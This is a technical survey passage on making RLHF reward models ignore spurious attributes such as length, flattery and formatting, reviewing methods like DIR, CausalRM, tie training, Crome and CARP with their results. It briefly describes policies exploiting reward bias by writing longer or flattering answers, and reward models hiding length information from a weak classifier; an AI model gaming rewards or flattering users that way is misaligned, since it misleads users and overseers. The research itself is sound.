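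The accuracy figures from the same benchmark are more informative. Li and colleagues say simple heuristics often suffice for its easy pairs, and they credit gains on the hard pairs to less reliance on superficial cues. With λ = 1, DIR ranked 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly and 47.9% of the hard ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. With λ = 10, the figures were 74.9% and 64.4%. Hard pairs may be hard for other reasons too, but the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41 points to 10, which suggests that the weaker penalty left most of the reliance on superficial cues in place. The stronger penalty reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a more general benchmark, and Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

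### Bold text and a flattering prefix

To test formatting, Li and colleagues added corrupted pairs to 71,600 ordinary ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred response differed from the rejected one only in using bold, and in another 1.4% it differed only in using lists. That was enough to make an ordinary reward model choose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. A model trained with DIR chose them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. Deleting the corrupted pairs worked as well on this measure (49.0% and 52.5%), but that model did worse on RewardBench. DIR scored 6.5 to 8.7 points higher than the ordinary model on three of the four parts of RewardBench and 5.3 points lower on the other.

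This is DIR's clearest success, though a rate near 50% shows only that the model has no preference on average. It could still favour bold text in half the pairs and plain text in the rest.

To test flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to responses in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs. The chosen response contained the added phrase in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on test pairs where the rejected response began with the phrase. DIR had the highest accuracy on the altered test pairs in eight of the nine settings.

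But a model can score well on such pairs by penalizing the phrase. A model that ignored the phrase would be about equally accurate on altered and ordinary pairs. The table gives the accuracy on altered pairs minus the accuracy on ordinary ones, in percentage points, averaged over the three amounts of contamination.

| How often the phrase went to the chosen response | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
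| 30% | +5.6 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
| 50% | −1.3 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| 70% | −3.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

DIR removed most of the preference for the phrase when the training data favoured it, but left most of the aversion when the data counted against it. InfoRM, which isn't told which attribute to ignore, came closer to zero than DIR in every row. The paper gives no error margins, and differences of a point or two could be chance. Still, these results don't show that naming the attribute made the reward model ignore it more reliably than general compression did.

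Penalising two attributes together weakened the effect on each. At 40% contamination, when the phrase favoured chosen responses, accuracy on the altered pairs was 82.6% for an ordinary model, 88.6% with a penalty on flattery alone and 84.4% with penalties on both flattery and length.

### Policies trained on DIR

Li and colleagues also trained policies on the length-debiased reward models and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2%, compared with 63.9% for the policy trained with the next best reward model and 63.3% for one trained with a public Skywork reward model. From a weaker starting policy, DIR reached 59.3% and the next best method reached 57.9%. The DIR policy's answers were also shorter, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline.

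Three of the nine benchmarks account for almost all of the advantage over the Skywork model in the first comparison. One of them is RACE, a reading test on which scores ranged from 54% to 79% depending on the reward model. The highest RACE score came from subtracting a length penalty from the reward, the method with the lowest overall average. Such large swings on one test make the averages hard to interpret. The averages also don't measure length bias, because a policy can answer more questions correctly for many reasons.

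### Training against an adversary

DIR's classifier is a form of adversary, a second model trained to extract information that the main model should not contain. The more common way to use an adversary is gradient reversal, where the adversary learns to predict the attribute from the representation and training then changes the representation to make those predictions worse.

An adversary can also take the reward score as input instead of the representation. *GUARD* (2025) uses one to reduce the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories, such as types of harm. The paper reports almost neutral results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests for stereotypes, and applies the method to 19 harm categories in a safety dataset. But if the category belongs to the prompt, an adversary that receives raw scores may detect only the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's scores,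 and training could defeat the adversary by shifting those constants. A position paper on the same approach, *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, lists attributes that don't fall into discrete categories as an open problem.

Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to avoid naming attributes. It splits the reward model's representation into two channels and computes the reward from only one. The other is meant to collect irrelevant information, such as length. Both channels have an InfoRM-style compression penalty, and another penalty encourages the two together to reconstruct the original representation. A linear adversary learns to predict the labeller's choice from the discarded channel, and gradient reversal removes the information the adversary uses.

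In this design, the adversary removes information about preferences from the discarded channel. This does not remove length from the channel that sets the reward, and could even push length there. In the running example, length alone picks the better response in 80% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the discarded channel contained length, the adversary could therefore predict preferences well from it, and gradient reversal would drive length out of that channel. The reconstruction penalty discourages losing length altogether, so the only place left for it is the channel that sets the reward. Only the compression penalty discourages keeping length there.

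The measurements are better than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues grouped chosen mathematics solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 without the adversary, 0.14 with a single compressed channel and 0.09 with an MMD penalty on length. The adversary clearly made reward vary less with length in this test. But the argument applies only where length predicts the label in the training data. If length barely predicts whether a mathematics solution is correct, the adversary has no effect on where the model stores length, and the result is no evidence that the method would work on an attribute that does predict the label.

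A second experiment does test a predictive attribute. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The table gives accuracy on test pairs like the training data, before and after these changes.

| | Unaltered data | With the phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
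| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

In 42% of the test pairs, exactly one response has the phrase. A model that always preferred that response would be right in half of those pairs. If it matched the ordinary model's usual accuracy on the rest, it would lose 8.7 points overall. The ordinary model lost more than that, presumably because it also learned less about content when the phrase accounted for most of the labels. CausalRM lost much less than 8.7 points.

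So either the adversary did not cause the harm that the design seems likely to cause, or other parts of the method outweighed it. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on the altered test by 3.3 points, while removing both compression penalties lowered it by 24.6. Compression appears to produce most of the gain here, as it may have for InfoRM in the experiment with "Yes, you are right." It is unclear why compression works so well, since a bottleneck should keep a phrase this predictive.

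### PRISM's kernel and correlation penalties

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalises several named attributes without estimating mutual information. Its method, PRISM, is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. The method needs a numerical value for each attribute, such as a word count or a language model's rating of tone.

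PRISM replaces the usual training loss with −log σ(D − λ₁K), where D is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one and K is near 1 when the two responses have similar attributes, such as length and tone, and near 0 when they differ. Pairs of similar length and tone therefore need a larger lead to reach the same loss, which gives them more influence on training. In these pairs, length and tone cannot explain the labeller's choice.

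The other change penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute across a batch. As the first row of the opening table shows, this would penalize the reward that equals quality but not q − 0.6l. The penalty also uses raw rewards from different prompts, so the arbitrary constants affect it.

### When the classifier finds nothing

If a classifier predicts from the hidden states which response is longer with 80% accuracy, and both answers are equally common, the hidden states contain at least 0.28 bits of information about which is longer. A classifier that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that the hidden states lack this information, since a better classifier might succeed.

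The same problem affects CLUB. Li and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound when q gives the true probabilities of b, but a trained classifier only approximates them. If the classifier outputs 50% for every input, CLUB is exactly zero, however much information about length H contains, and the training log looks the same as it would if the method had worked.

A simple classifier can miss information that is fully present. Suppose H contains two numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that differ when the chosen response is longer and match when it is shorter. Neither number alone predicts whether the chosen response is longer. A linear classifier trained to report probabilities does best by predicting 50% every time, but a two-layer network can learn the rule. Training a reward model against a weak classifier can produce such arrangements, because encoding the information in a form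 the classifier cannot detect lowers the penalty as much as deleting it.

How much this matters depends on how the model turns H into a score. If it uses a single linear layer, as is usual, the lead D is a linear function of the hidden states. A two-layer classifier can approximate any simple rule based on D, so if a well-trained one can't predict which response is longer, D probably contains little information about it. A linear classifier gives less assurance because it could miss a pattern where large leads in either direction go with longer chosen responses.

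Sample size is another limit. DIR estimates its penalty from batches of 128 pairs. For a classifier that guesses, the share of correct answers in such a batch has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so one batch is too small to reliably distinguish a classifier that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses. Averaging over many batches reduces the error, but the representation keeps changing from batch to batch.

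Recording only which response is longer also hides some kinds of dependence on length. A reward model that favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones could satisfy the penalty, because knowing which response is longer might not help predict which one the model prefers.

### Cleaning the representation or the score

DIR penalises information about b in the representation H, although only the score reaches the policy. This is stricter than penalising information in the score, because a score difference computed from H can't contain information about b if H has none, but H can contain information that the score doesn't. In the experiment described earlier, the language model BERT held information about where phrases begin but hardly used it.

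The stricter requirement, removing an attribute from the representation, can do harm when the attribute is sometimes relevant. If a user asks for a summary of under 100 words, the reward model has to represent length to judge whether the summary complies. A penalty on the score alone would let the model compute length and combine it with the request, but would still discourage it from rewarding short answers in a dataset where many users ask for them.

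After training, a developer can check both the hidden states and the score differences by freezing the reward model and training a new, larger classifier to predict length from each, using pairs the reward model has not seen. If the classifier can predict length from the hidden states but not from the score differences, the model still encodes length but its score differences don't reveal it. If the classifier fails on both, the penalty has probably made them statistically independent of length on data of this kind, though not necessarily counterfactually invariant to it.

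## Can tied pairs teach an evaluator to ignore variables nobody has named?

DIR removes only the attributes that a developer lists. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, a method that in principle needs no list and leaves the loss unchanged. A developer collects tied pairs, each consisting of two responses of equal quality to the same prompt, and adds them to the ordinary preference pairs. A coin flip decides which response in each tied pair is labeled as preferred.

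Two equally good responses usually differ in something, such as length or tone. Tied pairs are labeled at random, so none of these differences predicts the label, and a reward model that relies on any of them has a higher loss on those pairs.

### Does more data remove a spurious attribute?

The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r = w·φ, and that training can change only the weights w. Some features determine quality (the paper calls these causal), while the others are spurious. The theory also assumes that the weights move so little that the reward differences between responses stay well below one point. The paper states its results for direct preference optimization (DPO), but they apply equally to a linear reward model whose weights start at zero. This section gives the version for that reward model.

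Let Δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. For small leads, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately −½μ + ¼Σw, where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ. Setting it to zero gives

w = 2 Σ⁻¹ μ.

A spurious feature can affect this solution if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if differences in it correlate with differences in a causal feature. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are not all zero unless these two effects cancel exactly. Both μ and Σ describe the source of the data, so more pairs from that source only make the estimate of w more precise. If the correlations change in deployment, part of the resulting error remains however much data the developer collects.

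Exact cancellation happens under the usual assumption about preference data. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true utility is w\*·φ, with no weight on spurious features. For small leads, μ is then ½Σw\*, and the solution is w = w\*. With unlimited data, the spurious weights would be zero. In the paper's simulation with such labellers, the spurious weights overshot early in training and then drifted downward.

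Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, say that preference training gives weight to every feature that correlates with true value, even with unlimited data and no mislabelled pairs. This is true only under a further condition, such as the reward model measuring quality imperfectly, like the earlier model that had only the cue c and used length to make up for what c missed. Real reward models probably meet this condition, since none can check every answer perfectly. Stopping training early can also leave weight on spurious features, because the first step follows μ, which includes anything that tends to accompany quality.

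### What a tied pair does to the loss

If one response in a tied pair leads by m points, the loss averaged over the two possible labels is

loss = −½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both responses get the same score (m = 0). It rises to 0.81 when either response leads by one point and to 1.13 when either leads by two.

Labelling a tied pair once, by coin flip, also has the right effect on average. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer one point higher than an equally good plain one. The slope of the loss pushes this lead up with a strength of 0.27 if the flattering answer is labelled better, and down with a strength of 0.73 if the plain one is. The average is a downward push of 0.23.

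When the two responses have the same causal features, those features cancel in m and only spurious differences remain. Training on the tied pair therefore directly affects only the spurious weights, and it affects the weight of every spurious feature that differs between the responses, whether or not anyone has noticed the difference.

Moya and colleagues also calculate how far the spurious weights shrink. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the variance of spurious differences in ordinary pairs, and s the variance in tied pairs. If both variances are the same in every spurious direction, the spurious weights shrink to at most

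αλ / ( αλ + (1 − α)s )

of their former size. With a quarter ties, this is 75% if ties vary as much as ordinary pairs, and 37.5% if they have five times the variance. The result requires a stability condition, roughly that adding ties doesn't strengthen the combined pull towards the spurious features. The condition holds automatically when spurious and causal features are uncorrelated.

The example with the cue c and length l shows that the type of tie matters as well. One way to make a tie is to write the same response in a long and a short version, so that the cue is identical. Another is to take two separately written responses of equal quality. Minimising the loss gives these rewards:

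| Tied pairs in the training data | Best reward | Weight of length relative to cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39c + 2.77l | 0.63 |
| 10%, edited | 3.98c + 1.16l | 0.29 |
| 25%, edited | 4.12c + 0.57l | 0.14 |
| 25%, separately written | 2.65c + 1.30l | 0.49 |

Separately written ties help much less. Only 32% of them differ in length, and in 18% the cue wrongly indicates a difference in quality, so training also lowers the weight of the cue. All four rewards rank every pair in the same order, because length affects the order only when two responses have the same cue. A test of ranking accuracy would therefore show no improvement, and a policy could still raise its reward by writing longer answers.

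### The neural network and the hotels

Moya and colleagues first tested tie training beyond linear models on a small neural network with artificial data. Each item had a hidden quality, causal features that reflected it with noise, and spurious features that also correlated with it during training. A fixed random network mixed all the features so that the reward model couldn't extract the causal ones directly. At test time, the researchers reversed the spurious features' correlation with quality.

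Without ties, accuracy on the reversed data stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, though the advantage appeared only with larger training sets. The theory predicts the lack of progress without ties, but the setup also favoured the shortcut. One spurious feature was a much clearer sign of quality than the causal features, because its noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, against 1.0 for theirs.

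In the second test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs. The researchers fine-tuned the model with DPO and tested it with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

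Each tied pair consisted of two hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive values of all seven spurious attributes, and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, the attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality, so the two hotels looked much alike.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
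|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The researchers added the ties to the full set of ordinary pairs, so the tie-trained models saw more data. That can't explain the whole gain, because models trained with informative ties scored 10 points higher on the reversed data than models trained with the same number of non-informative ones. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on the reversed data from 64.1% to 75.5%, about half the gain from making 50% of it ties, which raised accuracy to 86.4%.

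A model that ignored the seven attributes would do about equally well in all three columns. The best model is still 9.5 points worse when the correlation is removed than when it is intact, so it probably relies on the attributes. The reversed test can miss a weak preference for them, because when the attributes run exactly opposite to quality, two hotels of similar quality also have similar attributes, and a small weight on the attributes does not change their order. Random attributes can differ greatly between two hotels of similar quality, so a small weight can decide the choice.

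### Attributes nobody has named

None of these experiments tests whether tie training works on attributes the developer doesn't know about. The researchers made ties for the neural network by reversing the signs of the spurious features, and for the hotels by setting the spurious attributes by hand. Both methods require a list of the spurious variables.

The seven hotel attributes also move together in the informative ties, so these ties constrain only the attributes' combined effect. A reward that gave new buildings a bonus and large lobbies an equal penalty could score both hotels equally. The reversed test also moves the attributes together, so it would not reveal the problem. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that ties reduce spurious weights only along the directions in which the tied responses vary. Covering unknown attributes would take ties in which tone, length, formatting and much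 else differ in many combinations.

A developer with a large collection of tied pairs can choose the most useful ones without naming what differs in them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Some ties increase total reliance on spurious features, because the other weights readjust. The paper proposes training a model on ordinary pairs first, measuring the gap between its scores for the two responses in each available tie, and keeping the ties with the largest gaps.

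On a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. For a second task, the researchers inserted emojis into real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, usually putting more in the safe answer. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

Moya and colleagues point out that accuracy on reversed data can also rise if training makes the model penalize the spurious attributes instead of ignoring them, so they also tested on data where the attributes were unrelated to quality. In a linear simulation, adding all 500 available ties raised accuracy on such data from 71.0% to 81.1%, a gain that penalizing the attributes would not produce. Accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the spurious attributes had been helping there.

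Here too, the researchers made the ties by editing known attributes, for example by deleting emojis. In both papers' language-model experiments, they trained a policy directly with DPO. The only reward models they trained were linear models and small networks on artificial data. It is still unknown whether a varied set of natural ties would reduce flattery or length bias in a reward model built on a large language model.

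### Who decides that two answers are equal?

With tie training, people don't have to name spurious attributes, but they do have to recognise equal quality, which may be no easier. Rough equality is enough, though. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues used near-ties whose causal features had a variance of 0.1 and whose spurious features had a variance of 5. The spurious weights still fell sharply, and the causal weights moved closer to what training on causal features alone would give.

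Many developers may already have suitable data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training. But it also reports that adding ties to the original form of DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. The hotel experiment showed no such decline, but its tied responses were designed to differ greatly in spurious features. Ordinary ties may behave more like the separately written ones in the cue example, which reduced the evaluator's reliance on a genuine sign of quality as well as on length.

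A more serious problem is a judge who is misled by appearances. Suppose the judge's impression of a response is q + kf, where q is quality, f is flattery and k is positive. Two responses then seem equal to the judge when the more flattering one is lower in quality by k times the difference in flattery. If the reward is aq + bf, the more flattering response's reward exceeds the other's by (b − ak) times the difference in flattery, which is zero when b = ak. Training the reward to treat these false ties as equal therefore moves it towards the judge's trade-off between quality and flattery, and would introduce a preference for flattery into a reward that had none.

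Training on ties can still help if the people who judge the ties are more careful than those who label the ordinary pairs. A confident tone might sway someone who reads two answers quickly but not someone who checks the facts. If fact-checkers supply the ties, training will reduce the weight the evaluator gives to a confident tone, though not to anything that misleads the fact-checkers too. Since a small share of ties can have a large effect, a developer may be able to take this extra care with the ties even if it can't with the whole dataset.

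### Coin flips or targeted pairs

Tie training weakens spurious correlations by changing the data, and one objection is that this avoids the problem. But the developer doesn't have to name or measure the unwanted attribute, because labeling a tied pair by coin flip breaks the link between the label and every difference in the pair at once. The usual way to weaken a correlation is to add pairs in which the better response scores lower on the unwanted attribute, such as a correct plain answer that beats a wrong flattering one, and this requires the developer to name the attribute and measure it.

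Targeted pairs have a stronger effect per pair. The table shows how strongly each kind of pair lowers the weight on flattery when the two responses differ by one point of flattery. It assumes that the reward model gives the better response in the targeted pair almost no extra reward for its quality.

| Current weight on flattery | Tied pair (average) | Targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
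| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.23 | 0.27 |

Tied pairs stop affecting an attribute's weight once it reaches zero, and push it back up if it becomes negative. Targeted pairs keep pushing the weight down, so too many of them produce a reward model that penalises the attribute. This may have happened to the reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise wordy answers, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity.

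A developer could also ask judges to pick the slightly better response in each near-tie and train on their choices instead of on a coin flip. With a perfect judge, this would add a little information about quality. But when the difference in quality is tiny, even a slight liking for flattery can decide the judge's choice, and the labels would favour flattery in the pairs meant to teach the evaluator to ignore it.

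## How can an evaluator be made to depend on a variable?

Constraints that only require a reward model to ignore certain variables cannot rule out one that gives every response the same score. Such a model ignores length, flattery and the user's sex, but it also ignores correctness. It satisfies counterfactual invariance, independence and separation for any attribute, and it minimizes the MMD penalty, the IRM penalty and the loss on tied pairs.

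In practice the Bradley–Terry loss rules out a reward model that gives every response the same score, but it favours any variable that helps predict the labels. A reward model that can no longer use length may therefore come to depend on correctness or on jargon.

### A signed change of sufficient size

A requirement of dependence needs a direction and a size. Let X(z) again be the input with the attribute set to z and all else fixed. If z₁ is better than z₀, the requirement is

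r(X(z₁)) − r(X(z₀)) ≥ m for every input X, where m > 0.

This rules out both a constant reward and r = −q. The condition must hold on every input, because a reward that adds three points for correctness on half of all questions and subtracts one point for it on the rest has an average effect of +1 but still favours wrong answers on half the questions.

The margin m determines how much the policy learns from the attribute. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.001 between a correct and an incorrect answer changes their odds by 1%, while a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The margin should also exceed the combined effect of all the attributes that shouldn't count.

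The obvious training data are pairs that differ only in the attribute, with the better version labelled as preferred. Like training on pairs that target flattery, training on these pairs keeps pushing up the better version's lead in score, however large it already is, which is an advantage when the score should depend on the attribute.

### Crome: better and worse versions of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to produce such pairs. Its method, Crome, first asks the language model which attributes determine the quality of an answer, for instance factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers along one attribute at a time, improving those that are weak on the attribute and degrading those that are strong.

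Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs could teach a preference for length. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which carry a tie label and the same loss as in tie training. The researchers compared several ways of making them:

- **Irrelevant question:** put two existing answers under an unrelated question, where neither is of any use.
- **Aligned rewrite:** rewrite the rejected answer until its content matches the chosen one, keeping its style.
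- **Paraphrase:** reword an answer without changing its content.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried a mixture of irrelevant questions and aligned rewrites, and a version with no neutral pairs. Every version with neutral pairs beat the one without. Irrelevant questions gave the best average on RewardBench, and aligned rewrites did best on reWordBench, which rewords or adds clutter to the same test items without changing their meaning. They point out that both kinds of rewriting can change the content by accident, whereas an irrelevant question requires no rewriting.

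The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made from responses to other prompts.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM with the two larger models. For evaluators that read both answers together, Crome with Gemma-2-9B led RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the pairs and by 2.6 points when the smaller Gemma-3-27B did, so the method depends partly on which model writes the pairs.

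The evidence that Crome ignores superficial changes is weaker than its benchmark gains suggest. Crome beat RRM on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of alteration. But Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and reWordBench, and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome already had most of its lead on the unaltered items.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised model, that the number of examples Crome needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Crome includes neutral pairs largely because this assumption fails in real text.

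A reward can also match the labels on irrelevant questions while still depending on length. Suppose it is q + l for answers that address the question, where q is quality and l is length, and zero for all others. Two answers paired with an unrelated question both score zero, so they tie as labelled, but the reward still increases with length for on-topic answers. A preference for length would do most harm there, because a policy in training writes mostly on-topic answers.

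These pairs do force the reward model to use the question. The same two answers are labeled with a winner under their own question and a tie under an unrelated one, so the model can fit both labels only if its preference between the answers depends on the question.

### Does the score depend on the prompt?

A score can change with the prompt without helping anyone choose a response, because the change may be only in the prompt's constant. A better test takes two prompts and the right answer to each. Suppose x₁ asks for the capital of France and x₂ for the capital of Italy, with y₁ = "Paris" and y₂ = "Rome". Then the requirement is

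[ r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂) ] + [ r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) ] ≥ m.

Any constant that belongs to a prompt cancels here, and so does any general liking for the word "Paris".

Ordinary training does little to enforce this requirement. Mao, Xu and colleagues observe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) that a preference dataset seldom contains the same two responses under different prompts, so a reward model can fit the labels by judging responses alone. They tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets after replacing the prompts with others drawn at random. The reward differences between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

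Some of that stability may be legitimate, since a coherent response is arguably better than a garbled one even when both miss the question. But two sensible answers to a question about tax should score about the same when the question is swapped for one about gardening. If one still scores much higher, that suggests the model was mostly scoring something other than how well the answers fit the question.

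Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. This changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps did. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution.

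They conclude that understanding the question matters less than people assume. Another explanation is that a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal, so a reader can reconstruct the question from it. The same redundancy makes unawareness fail as a fairness method, but here it helps the evaluator. Their other tests support this explanation. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones, or pairing the solution with a different question, changed the scores more than deleting the question did. The reward model therefore does compare the question with the solution when it has both. However, the researchers measured the absolute size of these changes, so the results don't show whether the scores moved in the right direction.

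### Separating the prompt's part of the reward

Mao and colleagues try to reduce the part of a preference that would exist under any prompt. They split the chosen response's lead D into a prompt-free part D₂, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part D₁ = D − D₂. They choose D₂ so that

average of σ( D − D₂ ) = ½,

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these two responses. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the lead is three points under one and one point under the other. Then D₂ is 2, and the prompt-related part is +1 under one prompt and −1 under the other. A binary search finds D₂, so the method needs no second reward model.

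During training, the method updates the reward model on pairs with a small or negative D₂ and puts the others back for later. If the reward model has begun to favour long responses, pairs whose chosen response is longer will have a large D₂, so training concentrates on pairs whose chosen response is shorter. In a dataset where the longer response was chosen 80% of the time, the method raised a small model's RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 72% for ordinary training, 77% for RRM and 82% for the new method.

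Mao and colleagues ran an experiment that looks like a direct test of prompt dependence. They copied half the pairs in a dataset, added an instruction such as "Give a response that is as short as possible" to each copy's prompt, and reversed the label to match. A reward model has to use the instruction to fit both versions. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, their method gave 51.6%, and ordinary training without the copies gave 52.0%. But they explain that their method favoured the original pairs because the copies were easier to learn. The reward model may therefore have scored higher because it learned less from the copies, not because it learned to use their instructions. Scoring the same two responses under "as short as possible" and "as long as possible" would test this, since a model that uses the instructions should reverse its preference.

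### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARP, a method that directly rewards a response for fitting its prompt. CARP trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the response, on the idea that a response that addresses its prompt should contain enough information to identify the prompt.

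The decoder predicts the vector that a language model computes for the prompt, not the prompt's words. Its input is a list of features that a separate sparse autoencoder extracts from the language model as it processes the response. The squared error s of the prediction measures how badly the response fits the prompt. Training used 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt share its subject but differ in style, so style helps little with the prediction.

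The decoder was tested on preferred responses and versions of them that a language model had rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The original had lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With only one response per prompt in training, this fell to 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so training on several responses to the same prompt helped more than adding prompts.

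However, the decoder was only 48.7% accurate at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error measures something independent of people's preferences. It also means that fit to the prompt is of little use for ranking ordinary competing answers, which are nearly all on topic.

CARP adds the error to the reward model's loss:

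loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ + k(s⁺ − s⁻) ),

where the plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected response. With enough flexibility, the reward model ends up at the ordinary reward minus k·s. The developer thus sets both the direction and the size of the dependence, as the formal requirement demands. But by the same formula, any preference for length in the ordinary reward remains, and CARP merely adds a bonus for fit.

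CARP performed better in experiments than its formula implies. On a test comparing longer and shorter versions of the same answer, where 50% would mean no preference for either length, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 24.6% and CARP scored 48.0%. When one of two long versions drifted slightly off topic, CARP preferred the other in 64.2% of cases, while the ordinary model did so in 50.0%. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Choosing the best of eight responses with CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and left the unadjusted win rate at 41.0%.

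Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and by four points in a smaller model. A refusal contains less information about a harmful request than an answer that complies with it, so the decoder treats the refusal as a poor fit. Lu and colleagues switch the bonus off for the most extreme 7% of pairs, which only partly solves the problem. They also acknowledge that a false answer can score well if it is on topic. A response that only restated the question would presumably score well too.

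### When the prompt's own constant matters

Each prompt's constant does matter when a developer selects training data across prompts, such as by keeping the best 30% of a large pool of responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models to match people's average rating for each prompt as well as the differences between responses. The responses these models selected were rated 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone. The benefit disappeared when each prompt was matched to another prompt's average instead of its own.

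The model trained on differences alone ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3%, so a developer who looked only at this accuracy would choose the worse model for selecting data. The constants in existing reward models also carried some information. For all six public models tested, subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the ratings of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

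The evaluator must also depend on only part of the prompt, because a prompt may reveal the user's sex along with the question. Demir and colleagues score each response twice, once with its own prompt and once with a counterpart that differs only in the demographic detail. A response keeps its reward if it scores well with both prompts and loses some if it scores well only with its own. Both prompts contain the same question, so the policy still has to answer it.

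### Evidence against the user's opinion

Sycophancy calls for dependence and invariance at once: an evaluator should follow the evidence in a prompt and disregard the opinion that comes with it. Let D be the reward of answer A minus that of answer B. Let C be evidence that supports A, C′ evidence that supports B, and u the opinion the user states. One way to write the requirement is

D(C, u) ≥ m and D(C′, u) ≤ −m for every opinion u.

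The opinion may then change the size of the preference but can't reverse it, and changing the evidence must reverse it.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pair of conditions to policies. Pressure independence means that a policy responds the same way whether or not the user claims authority for an opinion. Evidence responsiveness means that it responds differently when the evidence supports the opposite view. The second condition requires only that the responses differ, so a policy that always argued against the evidence would satisfy it. The reward therefore has to favor responses that follow the evidence.

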